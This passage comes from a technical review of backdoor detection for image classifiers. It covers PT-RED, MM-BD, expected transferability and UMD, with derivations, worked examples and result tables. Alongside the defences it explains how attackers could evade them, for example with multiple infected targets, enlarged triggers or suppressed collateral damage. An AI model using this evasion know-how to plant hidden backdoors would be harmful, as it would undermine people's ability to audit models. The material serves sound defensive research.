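The CIFAR-10 experiments used 25 classifiers in each group. The main version of the test detected 92% of the models whose trigger was four altered pixels with one source class, 92% of those with a faint chessboard pattern and one source class, and all of those with the chessboard pattern and nine source classes. It flagged none of the 25 clean models. Raising the significance level to 0.2 or lowering it to 0.01 changed only the detection rate for the four-pixel trigger, which ranged from 84% to 96%.

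Some clean pairs also have small perturbations because the model already confuses the two classes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis estimate the perturbation size equivalent to this confusion and add it to the measured size. This raised detection of the four-pixel triggers from 92% to 96%. They acknowledge that two classes can be very similar even though the model rarely confuses them, and the correction does not help with such pairs.

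### A second infected label in the null distribution

The test has to exclude the suspicious values when fitting the null distribution. When Xiang, Miller and Kesidis fitted it to all 90 reciprocals, detection rates in the three groups fell to 48%, 44% and 52%. In the group with nine source classes, nine of the 90 class pairs were infected, so 10% contamination was enough to halve the detection rate. The ordinary Gamma fit lacks the median's resistance to outliers.

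A second infected label causes the same kind of contamination, because the infected pairs that lead to one target are still among the 81 values used for the fit when the defender tests the other. Both papers assume a single target class, so the size of the effect has to be calculated.

Suppose clean reciprocals follow an exponential distribution, a simple case of the Gamma, with a mean of 1. If an attacker infects one label and all nine of its reciprocals equal 10, the defender sets those nine aside, so the fitted mean is still 1 and the final p-value is 0.004. If the attacker infects a second label in the same way, its nine reciprocals stay in the fit and raise the mean to 2. The p-value rises to 0.46 for both targets, and the test misses both.

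An all-to-all attack has the same effect in this example. Each target has only one infected pair, but the other nine targets contribute one each, so nine infected values remain in the fit. The test can therefore fail even when most class pairs are clean, as 80% are with two fully infected labels and 89% are with an all-to-all attack.

The defender could set aside more of the largest reciprocals, but would have to guess how many labels are infected. Excluding each additional label would also remove nine values from a sample that is already small for estimating such an extreme tail.

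### Looking for an unusually confident class

The *MM-BD* detector avoids the trigger search altogether. It examines the network's logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. For each class $c$, the defender looks for the input on which that class beats all the others by the largest margin:

$$r_c = \max_x \Big[\, g_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} g_k(x) \,\Big]$$

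where $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for input $x$. The search starts from random noise and can change every pixel. Wang, Xiang and colleagues repeat it from 30 starting points and keep the best result. They need no clean images, and they don't have to assume that the trigger is a patch, a faint pattern or anything else.

They expect the attacker's target to have the largest margin because the trigger, such as a sticker, is nearly the same in every poisoned image, while the natural features of a class vary. Images of birds, for example, differ in species, pose and lighting. The network overfits to the repeated pattern, which raises the target's logit and lowers the others.

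A linear model illustrates the argument. Let its score for class $c$ be $w_c \cdot x$, and suppose that training separates the correct class from every other class by at least $\tau$ on all training images. A clean image $x_s$ from source class $s$ then satisfies

$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x_s \ge \tau$$

where $t$ is the attacker's target. The poisoned copy contains an added trigger $v$ and has the label $t$, so

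$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot (x_s + v) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two lines cancels the clean image and leaves

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger alone must favour the target over the source class by at least $2\tau$, because it has to overcome the image's original class and then put the target ahead by $\tau$. This bound doesn't limit how large the margins of clean classes can be, so the expected gap between the target and clean classes still needs experimental support.

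The defender tests for the gap by setting aside the largest margin, fitting a Gamma distribution to the other $K-1$ and calculating a p-value as before. The table shows the share of infected models for which Neural Cleanse and *MM-BD*, in that order, flagged the correct target. Every class except the target was a source class, and each figure comes from 30 models.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
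| Patch in a single colour | 77% / 100% | 20% / 87% |
| Blended patch | 33% / 100% | 63% / 100% |
| One altered pixel | 37% / 100% | 67% / 100% |
| Faint chessboard over the image | 100% / 90% | 90% / 73% |

Neural Cleanse did better on the chessboard pattern, but *MM-BD* was much more consistent. *MM-BD* also wrongly flagged fewer clean models, with rates of 13% on CIFAR-10, 10% on GTSRB, and zero on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. When the attack used only one source class, which usually defeats a universal trigger search, *MM-BD* detected 77% to 90% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models. A test on CIFAR-10 took 27 seconds with *MM-BD* and 308 seconds with Neural Cleanse.

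The statistic doesn't depend directly on trigger size, but the patches in these experiments measured only three by three or five by five pixels, so the results provide little evidence about large opaque triggers. Stronger backdoors were easier to detect. Wang, Xiang and colleagues also tested an attack that poisons only images of the target class, without changing their labels. *MM-BD* detected one of ten such models when the attack succeeded 11% of the time, six when it succeeded 65% of the time and all ten at 94%.

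False alarms are harder to control with few classes, because a small number of margins gives a poor estimate of the null distribution. On CIFAR-10, which provides only nine margins, a nominal significance level of 5% produced false alarms in 11.3% of clean models. Lowering the level to 0.5% eliminated the false alarms but reduced detection from 91.3% to 82.3%.

An unusually large margin can also come from unbalanced training data. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained clean models with extra images of trucks, and the test began to flag these models when the imbalance became severe. They suggest imbalance may explain the false alarms on GTSRB, where some signs are much more common than others.

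### Several targets with large margins

*MM-BD* still looks for one outlying class. If two classes are targets, the defender leaves out one target's margin but still includes the other's when fitting the null distribution. Suppose the clean margins in a ten-class model average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and each target has a margin of 100. With one target, the p-value is far below one in a billion. With two, it is about 0.04, barely under the threshold. With three, it is about 0.28, so the test misses the attack even though seven of the ten classes are clean.

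Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested the extreme case on CIFAR-10. They trained ten models in which every class was a target with its own source class and small patch. They call this an all-to-all attack, although the original version used a single shared trigger. No clean class remains to estimate the null distribution from, and they describe outlier detection in this case as "clearly an ill-posed problem".

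Wang, Xiang and colleagues could still use the margins to distinguish the target classes in these models from the classes in ten clean models, by applying one threshold to all the models instead of making a separate comparison within each. For false-positive rates below 25%, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate was 0.2470 out of a possible 0.25, so the detection rate averaged nearly 99% over that range.

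That result depends on knowing what margins are normal for a clean model. The main version of *MM-BD* assumes the defender has no clean models for comparison. A buyer who can't train or obtain a clean model would need another way to set the threshold.

### Comparing the model with a repaired copy

A defender can create a reference from the suspect model itself. In *Pick your Poison*, the defender first repairs a copy of the model by training it on a small set of trusted images. The training keeps the copy's accuracy but moves its internal representation of images as far as possible from the original's. In the 2023 experiments, the repair removed the tested backdoors with trusted data equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 2.5% of ImageNet's, and lowered accuracy by at most 2%.

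The defender then searches for patterns to which the suspect model is more sensitive than the copy, and gives each class a score. Ordinary weaknesses should largely cancel out because both models share them. For example, a pattern that resembles an airplane should push images towards "airplane" in both. A planted trigger should work much better in the suspect model. *Pick your Poison* attributes many of Neural Cleanse's missed backdoors to ordinary patterns of this kind, because the search can settle on one of them instead of the planted trigger.

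Comparing each class with its own repaired version also removes the effect of differences in how hard clean classes are to reach. If the defender sets a fixed cut-off for the score, the test doesn't need a clean majority, unlike the MAD tests and the p-values. But if the defender looks for the class with the most unusual score, several infected classes could again mask one another.

The comparison works only if the repair weakens the backdoor, because a trigger that still works in the repaired copy would cancel out as a natural pattern does. *Pick your Poison* argues that when attackers can only poison training data, adding more poisoned images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Attackers who control the model's parameters, as anyone who supplies a finished model does, can make a backdoor both hard to remove and hard to detect.

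## Testing each class alone with a fixed threshold

Neural Cleanse cannot detect a backdoor in a classifier with only two classes, however small the trigger. Suppose the trigger norms are 12 and 64. The median is 38 and both norms are 26 away from it, so the MAD is 26. The smaller norm has an anomaly index of 26 / (1.4826 × 26), or 0.67. Qiu and colleagues proved that the index is 0.67 for any two different norms, which is below the detection threshold.

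With three classes the index can vary, but mostly by chance. The MAD of three norms is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbours, so the smallest norm looks extreme whenever the other two are close together. If three clean norms fall at random within some range, the test raises a false alarm about 25% of the time.

The p-value tests have the same difficulty, because with two classes they have only one value left, which is not enough to estimate a spread. Xiang and colleagues fit the null distribution of PT-RED to $(K-1)^2$ values, which is one value when $K = 2$. *MM-BD* sets aside the largest margin, which also leaves one.

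A fixed threshold would allow each class to be tested alone, but most statistics have no natural threshold. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, calculates an order-statistic p-value when there are enough classes and compares the largest margin with a constant when there are too few. A range of constants works well in its experiments, but margins are differences between logits, and their scale can vary between models.

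*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) proposes a statistic called expected transferability (ET), whose threshold is always one half. ET measures how often a change that fools the model on one image also fools it on another image of the same class.

### Moving a perturbation from one image to another

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed by gradient descent, that makes a model misclassify the image. Such perturbations exist even for clean models, but they tend to be specific to one image, whereas a trigger works on many.

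In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) measured this difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs. They computed a perturbation for each image and added it to the others. This changed 8% of predictions in clean networks and 30% to 81% in infected ones, depending on the network and the trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes related earlier work in which perturbing clean images disproportionately led to the attacker's target class.

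These rates depend on the strength of the perturbations, because very weak ones change almost nothing and very strong ones fool any model. Huster and Ekwedike therefore measured transfer at many strengths and trained a simple classifier to combine the results. For the TrojAI competition, they had at least 1,000 labelled training models in each of three rounds, a collection that a buyer with one suspicious model doesn't have.

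ET avoids the choice of strength by using the smallest perturbation that works on each image. For an image $x$, let $v^*$ be the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. A practical search only gets close to it, so Xiang and colleagues allow a small gap $\varepsilon$ and define the set of acceptable solutions as

$$V_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,v : \|v\|_2 - \|v^*\|_2 \le \varepsilon,\;\; f(x+v) \neq f(x)\,\}$$

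A second image $y$ of the same class belongs to the transferable set $T_\varepsilon(x)$ if at least one of these solutions also changes the prediction for $y$. ET is the probability that this happens for two images drawn independently from class $i$:

$$\mathrm{ET}_{i,\varepsilon} = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_i}\big[\,P(Y \in T_\varepsilon(X) \mid X)\,\big]$$

In a two-class model, a high ET for one class indicates that the other class is the target. For example, if the same small change makes the model classify all stop signs as speed limit signs, "speed limit" is the infected label.

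### The algorithm

The defender estimates ET from a small set of clean, correctly classified images:

1. Choose a possible target and take images from the other class.
2. For one of these images, start from a random perturbation and search for the smallest change that makes the model predict the target.
3. Add the result to each of the other images and record which of them change prediction.
4. Start again from a new random perturbation and add any newly fooled images to the record. Stop when a set number of consecutive starts have added nothing.
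5. Divide the number of recorded images by the number of other images. The average of this share over all starting images is the estimate of ET.
6. Repeat the process for the other class, and report a backdoor if either estimate exceeds one half.

The search uses several random starts because $y$ counts if any acceptable solution for $x$ works on it, and a single search finds only one solution and may miss the trigger. But extra starts can only add images to the record, so they raise the estimate for clean classes too. The stopping rule affects the statistic as well as limiting the computation.

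### Why the threshold is one half

Take two random images of the same class. Their perturbations may each work on the other image, neither may work, or only one may work. Let $P_{MT}$ be the probability of mutual transfer and $P_{NT}$ the probability of no transfer in either direction. Then

$$\mathrm{ET} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,(P_{MT} - P_{NT})$$

The proof is short. Call the two possible transfers $A$ and $B$. The images come from the same distribution, so both have probability ET, and

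$$2\,\mathrm{ET} = P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ or } B) + P(A \text{ and } B) = (1 - P_{NT}) + P_{MT}$$

Dividing by two gives the theorem. A pair with transfer in only one direction contributes exactly one half, so ET exceeds one half only when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer.

Suppose a defender has four images of stop signs, which form six pairs and allow twelve transfers. In a clean model, one pair might transfer both ways, two pairs one way and three not at all. That makes 2 + 2 = 4 successful transfers out of 12, an ET of 0.33. The formula gives the same result:

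$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{6} - \frac{3}{6}\right) = 0.33$$

In an infected model, four pairs might transfer both ways, one pair only one way, and one pair not at all. Nine of the twelve transfers would then succeed, so ET would be 0.75.

The theorem holds for both clean and infected models. To use one half as a threshold, the defender must also assume that mutual transfer is the less common outcome in a clean class and the more common one in an infected class.

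For an infected class, this is plausible as long as the trigger is the smallest change that works. Starting from almost any image, the search then finds the trigger or something similar, and the result works on almost every other image, so $P_{NT}$ is close to zero and ET is close to one.

For a clean class, suppose the smallest perturbation that fools the model on both images in a pair is larger than each image's own smallest perturbation by more than $\varepsilon$. Then no acceptable solution for either image can work on the other. If this is true of at least half of all pairs, $P_{NT}$ is at least one half, so $P_{MT}$ and ET are each at most one half. Real networks behave this way as an empirical regularity, which the theorem doesn't establish.

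The regularity needs checking because it can fail for a linear classifier. With a flat boundary between two classes, the smallest perturbation has the same direction for every image and differs only in length. For any two images, the longer perturbation works on both and the shorter works on only one, so ET is one half. If the search overshoots a little, both perturbations work on both images when the images are nearly the same distance from the boundary, and ET rises slightly above the threshold although the model is clean. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the best direction varies between images, which lowers transfer.

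### Results on two-class models

Xiang and colleagues built two-class problems from four datasets of colour photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and TinyImageNet) and from Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. They made 45 problems from CIFAR-10, one for each pair of its ten classes, and 20 from each of the other datasets. Some attacks added a faint pattern to the whole image and others replaced part of it with a patch.

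The defender used one of two searches. One looks for a small additive perturbation, as PT-RED does. The other is the mask-and-pattern search from Neural Cleanse. The threshold was one half throughout, and the table shows how many models each search classified correctly:

| Models | Additive search | Patch search |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, CIFAR-10 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Infected, other datasets | 91 of 100 | 58 of 60 |
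| Clean, CIFAR-10 | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| Clean, other datasets | 100 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

These are strong results for a case in which Neural Cleanse detects nothing. The threshold needed no labelled models and no adjustment between photographs and handwritten digits. Xiang and colleagues compared ET with three older statistics, the mask norm, the perturbation norm and a cosine similarity. The norms especially depend on image size and on how far apart the classes are, so a cut-off that suits digits need not suit photographs.

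The additive search missed nine of 145 infected models (about 6%) and flagged no clean ones. The patch search missed two of 105 infected models but flagged 14 of 145 clean ones (about 10%). An opaque patch probably transfers more easily than a faint pattern because it can cover what identifies an image and paint in features of the other class.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger's form would have to run both searches and accept a flag from either. On these models, that would detect at least 239 of the 250 backdoors, with the same 14 false alarms.

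### Several backdoors in a model with many classes

Xiang and colleagues extend the method to more classes by testing one class against all the others. To test "yield", for example, the defender pools images of all other signs, finds the smallest perturbation that makes the model classify each image as a yield sign, and measures how often that perturbation has the same effect on the other images. They report that the method also works on multi-class models with several attacks.

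Each class has its own ET, which is compared with a fixed threshold, so infected labels can't mask one another. In the invented ten-label model used earlier, Neural Cleanse missed every infected label once there were four. If each infected label has a separate trigger that works on nearly all images, its ET is near one regardless of the other labels, so the test could flag all ten labels even if all were infected.

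Even with a fixed threshold, testing more classes raises the chance of a false alarm. The patch search's false-alarm rate of 10% for two-class models corresponds to about 5% per class. If the same rate held for each class of a larger model, the test would flag 40% of clean ten-class models and 89% of clean 43-class models. The real rates may be lower, because a perturbation has to transfer between images of many different classes, which is harder. A defender could also raise the threshold, since ET should be far above one half when a trigger works on nearly every image.

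### Triggers that the search doesn't find

ET depends on a search that can represent the trigger. The two-class experiments covered additive patterns and patches, but always used the search that matched the trigger, so they don't measure how well ET works when the defender assumes the wrong type. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* warns that detectors which reconstruct triggers may fail when the attacker uses a different form from the one assumed.

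The perturbation doesn't always have to match the trigger exactly. One of Huster and Ekwedike's triggers reflected three pixels around their average brightness, so it brightened some images and darkened others. No fixed addition to the pixel values can reproduce that, yet perturbations still changed 79% of predictions in the infected convolutional network. Photographic filters are harder to detect because they change the whole image by a large amount. For these, Huster and Ekwedike searched for a small convolutional filter instead of a small change in pixel values, which improved detection.

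The trigger's size matters too, but relative to ordinary adversarial perturbations and not to other labels' triggers. If a tiny image-specific change already fools the model, the search for the smallest perturbation may never reach a larger trigger. Suppose it finds the trigger from a share $q$ of the images, the trigger works on every image, and other perturbations transfer 20% of the time. Then

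$$\mathrm{ET} = q + 0.2\,(1-q)$$

which exceeds one half when $q$ is above 0.375. The test can therefore tolerate many failed searches, but an attacker whose trigger is larger than the ordinary perturbation for most images could escape it.

The amount of computation grows with the number of images as well as the number of classes. With 20 images per target and five random starts for each, a ten-class model needs 1,000 searches, compared with ten in Neural Cleanse. Each search should take much less computation than a search for a universal trigger, because it has to fool the model on only one image. The same settings would require 128,300 searches for the face-recognition model with 1,283 labels.

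### Attacks on some source classes

Testing one class against all the others works best when the trigger affects all the others. Suppose it affects a share $s$ of the pooled images, and all other transfers succeed 20% of the time. Two random images are both from source classes with probability $s^2$, so

$$\mathrm{ET} = s^2 + 0.2\,(1-s^2)$$

In a ten-class model, a trigger that affects six of the nine other classes gives an ET of 0.56, and one that affects five gives 0.45. In an all-to-all attack, each target has only one source class and an ET of 0.21, so the test would miss every infected label. These figures are illustrative calculations.

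The two-class experiments can't test this weakness, because each target class has only one possible source class. Even an all-to-all attack is easy to detect in principle with two classes, because the trigger swaps them and both ET values rise.

A trigger can also affect classes that the attacker didn't choose, and this collateral damage can help the defender. The class-subspace paper describes an attack that reduces the damage. The attacker adds triggered images from those classes to the training data with their correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger on them. The paper found this attack substantially harder to detect than ordinary poisoning.

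The defender could instead calculate ET for one source class and one target at a time, which restores the two-class setting. CIFAR-10 would require 90 tests, and a natural backdoor between two similar classes could raise ET above one half for a clean pair. In their 2023 paper on UMD, Xiang and colleagues wrote that no existing unsupervised method could effectively detect attacks with arbitrary sources and targets. They still used transferability, but measured it between class pairs instead of between images.

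## Grouping class pairs that respond to the same trigger

An all-to-all trigger that turns stop signs into yield signs also turns yield signs into speed limit signs. If a defender recovers this trigger from the first class pair, it should also work on the second. UMD, the detector that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for a group of class pairs linked in this way before comparing trigger sizes. The defender can then exclude the suspicious pairs when estimating the usual size of clean triggers.

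The detector has four steps:

1. Recover a trigger for every class pair, using only images of the source class.
2. Measure how often each recovered trigger works on every other class pair.
3. Select a group of pairs whose triggers work on one another but rarely on pairs outside the group.
4. Compare the group's typical trigger size with the median and MAD of the remaining pairs.

In the main experiments, Xiang and colleagues ran the procedure twice on each model, once with PT-RED's search for faint perturbations and once with Neural Cleanse's search for patches. They counted a model as infected if either run flagged it. The perturbation search used 10 clean images per class, and the patch search used 20.

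### Measuring transfer

Let $a = (s,t)$ be a class pair and $\delta_a$ the trigger recovered for it. Its transferability to another pair $a' = (s',t')$ is the share of images from class $s'$ that the same trigger sends to $t'$:

$$T_{aa'} = P\big(f(\delta_a(X)) = t' \;\big|\; X \text{ from class } s'\big)$$

Xiang and colleagues define transferability using the expected classification loss, and the version here counts every miss as a loss of one. For example, suppose the defender adds the trigger recovered for "stop to yield" to 20 images of yield signs. If the model labels 18 of them as speed limits, the transferability to "yield to speed limit" is 0.9. The reverse direction needs a separate measurement because it uses a different recovered trigger.

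Triggers recovered from clean pairs should transfer less. There is no reason to expect the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 to also turn a 1 into a 7. They might turn a 5 into an 8, though. Xiang and colleagues found that recovered triggers can contain features of the target class, which transfer between clean pairs that share the target.

This happens more often when the defender uses many images, since a pattern that works on many different images is more likely to resemble the target class. UMD therefore worked better when the perturbation search used two to nine images per class. Xiang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 or more images per class and counting the transfers above a chosen level. If the count exceeds $2K(K-1)$, the defender halves the number of images and tries again.

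A single trigger can link at most $K$ pairs and so produce at most $K(K-1)$ high transfers. The limit is twice that maximum, or 180 for ten classes. The rule is less suitable for a model with several triggers. With ten classes, three separate all-to-one triggers would produce 3 × 9 × 8 = 216 high transfers, which exceeds the limit, so the defender would discard images because of genuine backdoors.

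### What the theorem guarantees

The search for a "stop to yield" trigger uses no images of yield signs. In principle, it could find a pattern that exploits the backdoor only on stop signs and so transfers poorly to other infected pairs. Xiang and colleagues prove a theorem that addresses this possibility. In their summary, a trigger recovered for one backdoor pair will likely cause only a small classification loss on all the other backdoor pairs.

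The theorem applies to any set of class pairs that could form an X2X attack. The analysis treats adding the trigger and classifying the result as one function, and it relies on Bayes classifiers, which have the lowest possible expected loss. A real network trained on a limited number of poisoned images only approximates a Bayes classifier, and the defender's search may stop before it finds the best trigger. Experiments therefore have to confirm the predicted high transfer between infected pairs.

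The theorem also can't rule out high transfer between clean pairs, since Xiang and colleagues observed it when pairs shared a target. But the statistic doesn't require the attacker's trigger to be small. The analysis allows triggers of any size, including ones that change with each image.

### Choosing the group

Nobody tells the defender how many pairs are infected or how high a transfer has to be to count as suspicious. UMD avoids both choices by maximising an objective over groups $\hat{A}$ of class pairs:

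$$H(\hat{A}) = \min_{a\in\hat{A}} \frac{\sum_{a'\in\hat{A}\setminus a}(T_{aa'}+T_{a'a})}{2(|\hat{A}|-1)} \;-\; \max_{a\notin\hat{A}} \frac{\sum_{a'\in\hat{A}}T_{a'a}}{|\hat{A}|}$$

The first term averages each member's transfers to and from the rest of the group and takes the lowest average, so one pair with a low average is enough to make the term low. The second term is the highest average transfer from the group to any pair outside it. No two members may have the same source class.

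Suppose a model has four classes (stop, yield, speed limit and no entry) and an all-to-all trigger that sends each class to the next, with "no entry" going to "stop". The trigger works 90% of the time, and the search recovers it from all four infected pairs. Transfers within this group are 0.9. The transfer to an outside pair such as "stop to speed limit" is at most 0.1, because 90% of the triggered stop signs go to "yield". The objective for the group is therefore at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

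If the defender selected only three of the infected pairs, the first term would still be 0.9. But the fourth pair would be outside the group and receive an average transfer of 0.9, so the objective would be zero. Xiang and colleagues point out that without the second term, the method would tend to select only the two pairs with the highest mutual transfer.

Checking every possible group would take too long, so UMD builds a group one pair at a time, each time adding the permitted pair that gives the highest objective. When the group reaches its maximum size, the defender keeps the version of it that had the highest objective. Xiang and colleagues repeat this from five starting points and keep the best result.

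### A MAD without the suspicious pairs

UMD selects a group even in a clean model, so the defender still has to decide whether the group is evidence of a backdoor. For this, UMD returns to trigger size. Let $z_a$ be the average size of the trigger recovered for pair $a$. As in PT-RED, the defender uses the reciprocal $1/z_a$, which is large for small triggers, and estimates the MAD only from pairs outside the group:

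$$\sigma = \operatorname*{median}_{a\notin\hat{A}} \Big|\, \frac{1}{z_a} - \operatorname*{median}_{a'\notin\hat{A}} \frac{1}{z_{a'}} \Big|$$

The anomaly score is the distance between the two medians in scaled MADs:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname*{median}_{a\in\hat{A}} (1/z_a) \;-\; \operatorname*{median}_{a\notin\hat{A}} (1/z_a)}{1.4826\,\sigma}$$

The model counts as infected if $r$ exceeds the threshold corrected for the number of pairs outside the group. At a significance level of 5%, the threshold is about 3.2 for a ten-class model with ten pairs in the group.

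In the four-class model, the recovered triggers might have these invented sizes:

| Source class | To "stop" | To "yield" | To "speed limit" | To "no entry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 25 | 48 | 62 |
| Yield | 42 | – | 25 | 56 |
| Speed limit | 70 | 38 | – | 25 |
| No entry | 25 | 52 | 45 | – |

Multiplying the reciprocals by 1,000 for readability gives 40 for each infected pair and 14 to 26 for the clean ones. Across all twelve pairs, the median is 23.0 and the scaled MAD is 8.9. An infected pair therefore scores (40 − 23.0) / 8.9 = 1.9, below even Neural Cleanse's uncorrected threshold of 2.

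Without the four infected pairs, the median of the other eight is 20.0 and the scaled MAD is 4.4. The score rises to 4.5, above the corrected threshold of about 2.5 for eight pairs, so the defender detects the attack. The triggers are the same in both calculations, but including the infected pairs had doubled the MAD.

The correction matters most when there are few classes. An all-to-all attack infects 33% of the class pairs in a four-class model and 11% in a ten-class model. In the ten-class model, the MAD increases by about 15%, based on the earlier calculation for normally distributed data.

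Using the group's median trigger size instead of its smallest protects against false alarms from natural backdoors, because a single extreme value has little effect on the median of a larger group.

An attacker can still escape detection at this last step by enlarging the trigger. If the triggers recovered for the infected pairs in the example were larger than about 32, the score would fall below the threshold, even though UMD had grouped the pairs correctly and every clean trigger was at least 38. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports a similar failure in two of nine networks, where UMD grouped the right pairs but scored them below the threshold. UMD identified backdoor pairs in four of the other networks.

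### Detection rates and false alarms

On the 280 attacked classifiers on which Neural Cleanse and the four other older detectors did so poorly, UMD gave these results:

| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked models flagged, average of five settings | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| All-to-one | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| All-to-all | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest of the five settings | 85% | 80% | 75% |
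| Clean models flagged | 10% | 10% | 20% |

This is a large improvement on Neural Cleanse for all-to-all attacks. K-Arm was the closest competitor, with averages of 74%, 87% and 77%, and unlike UMD it detected every all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. But K-Arm's thresholds came from the scores of labelled models, whereas UMD's came from the formula.

The false-alarm rates of 10% to 20% exceed the nominal 5%, but they amount to four of 30 clean models. Each model went through two searches, either of which could flag it. Two independent tests at 5% would flag nearly 10% of clean models, or about three of 30. The results are compatible with a threshold that works as intended, but 30 models are too few to tell whether the true rate is 5% or 25%.

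UMD also identifies which class pairs are infected. In the models it flagged, it found on average 88% to 100% of the infected pairs on CIFAR-10, depending on the setting, 72% to 90% on GTSRB and 65% to 96% on Imagenette. The lowest figure is for all-to-all attacks on Imagenette, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that natural backdoors between similar classes are the cause.

They don't report how many clean pairs ended up in the groups, because a group contains at most $K$ of the $K(K-1)$ pairs, which keeps the error small as a share of all clean pairs. But if a defender's report listed a ten-pair group with 65% of the infected pairs, three or four of the pairs in that group would be clean.

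### What the grouping contributes

To test whether transferability and clustering are necessary for UMD, Xiang and colleagues compared it with two simpler versions. One was the plain MAD test described earlier, which uses all pairs. The other added transferability to trigger size as a second statistic but didn't form groups. They ran the comparison on CIFAR-10 models with the faint X as the trigger, ten for each of four attack settings, plus the ten clean models.

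| | Attacked models flagged | Clean models flagged | Infected pairs found, by setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD test on all pairs | 100% | 100% | 72% to 94% |
| Transferability without clustering | 100% | 60% | 45% to 82% |
| UMD | 90% to 100% | 10% | 83% to 100% |

Grouping did not improve sensitivity here, because the simpler versions already caught every attack. It did reduce false alarms, which stricter confidence levels failed to do for either alternative.

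The comparison changes several things at once, so we can't separate the effect of a cleaner MAD from the effect of the group median. With ten classes, the median is probably more important, because the infected pairs contaminate the MAD only slightly and the plain test's problem was clean models with a few very small triggers. In a model with four or five classes, leaving out the infected pairs should matter more.

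Penalising class features during the search might reduce false alarms further. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* adds such a penalty to PT-RED's search, one of the two that UMD uses, and explains it with a linear classifier. In such a classifier, the weights of a clean class are a combination of its own training images, so any input at right angles to all of those images gets a score of zero. The weights of an infected class also contain triggered images from other classes, so an input at right angles to the class's own images can still get a nonzero score. The penalty should therefore make it harder for the search to reach a clean target class by drawing that class's own features.

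### Harder attacks

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on two more complicated triggers, with ten CIFAR-10 models for each setting. It detected 80% to 100% of the models in which the trigger slightly warped the image and 90% of those with a blended pattern. For both triggers, they replaced UMD's two usual searches with one that looks for a common change in the network's internal activations. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to run this search as well as the usual two, which could cause more false alarms.

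Four further tests changed the attack itself:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Models detected |
|---|---|
| Invisible trigger that differs from image to image | 10 of 10 |
| Clean-label attack, which poisons only images of the target class | 6 of 10 |
| A single infected class pair | 8 of 10 |
| Three separate all-to-one triggers | 10 of 10 |

UMD's success on a single class pair is surprising because it always selects at least two pairs. That success depends on collateral damage, which creates extra pairs to group with the original one.

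An attacker can reduce this damage by training the model to ignore the trigger on other classes. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the programme put triggers on non-source classes when it built poisoned models, so that a network would learn the intended behaviour and not simply classify the patch. If such a model has only one infected pair, UMD could have nothing to group.

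The original method is also weak against three separate triggers. In a ten-class model, each trigger infects nine class pairs, so removing one group of nine still leaves 18 infected pairs among the 81 used to compute the MAD, or 22%. Xiang and colleagues therefore extended UMD to select five groups one after another, compute the median and MAD from the pairs outside all five, and test each group separately.

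Across the ten models, the extended version identified 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly reported two other groups as backdoors. The extension corrects the contamination as long as the defender selects enough groups and enough clean pairs remain. The defender has to choose the number of groups in advance, and the five used here were comfortably more than the three triggers in each model.

### An independent test

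UMD did less well in later tests. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other detectors on five datasets. Each combination of dataset and attack type had 160 infected models, with eight kinds of trigger, and 160 clean ones. On all-to-all attacks, UMD was still the best of the older detectors, classifying 76.1% of the models correctly on average. The CIFAR-10 figure was 74.6%, whereas the 2023 results correspond to an accuracy of about 92% if infected and clean models count equally.

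The wider range of triggers probably explains part of the difference. Several of the eight triggers vary with the image or distort it, and neither of UMD's usual searches can represent such changes exactly.

Detection accuracy fell to 57.7% when the attacker had used adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs. Half the models were infected, so guessing would give 50%. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that this kind of training often removes the signs that earlier detectors rely on.

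Some of the figures in the UMD paper are hard to interpret. Neural Cleanse is listed at 23.1% accuracy on all-to-all attacks, but half the models in the benchmark are clean, so a detector that never flagged anything would get 50%. To score 23.1%, Neural Cleanse would have to flag most clean models and miss most infected ones. The older methods' low scores may therefore partly reflect how the benchmark set them up or scored them.

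On models from the TrojAI competition, UMD's accuracy was 80.4% in round 1 and 56.9% in round 4. The networks and triggers changed between rounds, so the decline has no single clear cause. Mirzaei and colleagues describe UMD as limited to specific attack types and a single trigger pattern. TrojAI models could contain several triggers, each with its own source and target class, which suits UMD poorly because it needs many class pairs to share one trigger.

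### Repairing the detected pairs

With a list of infected pairs, a defender can repair a model without patching every possible pair. Xiang and colleagues used the repair method from Neural Cleanse, but added each recovered trigger only to images from its pair's source class.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Two class pairs | 98.1% / 1.4% | 92.4% / 92.2% |
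| Five class pairs | 93.3% / 1.4% | 92.7% / 92.3% |
| Eight class pairs | 91.2% / 7.2% | 92.8% / 92.3% |
| All-to-all | 89.9% / 11.2% | 93.7% / 91.9% |

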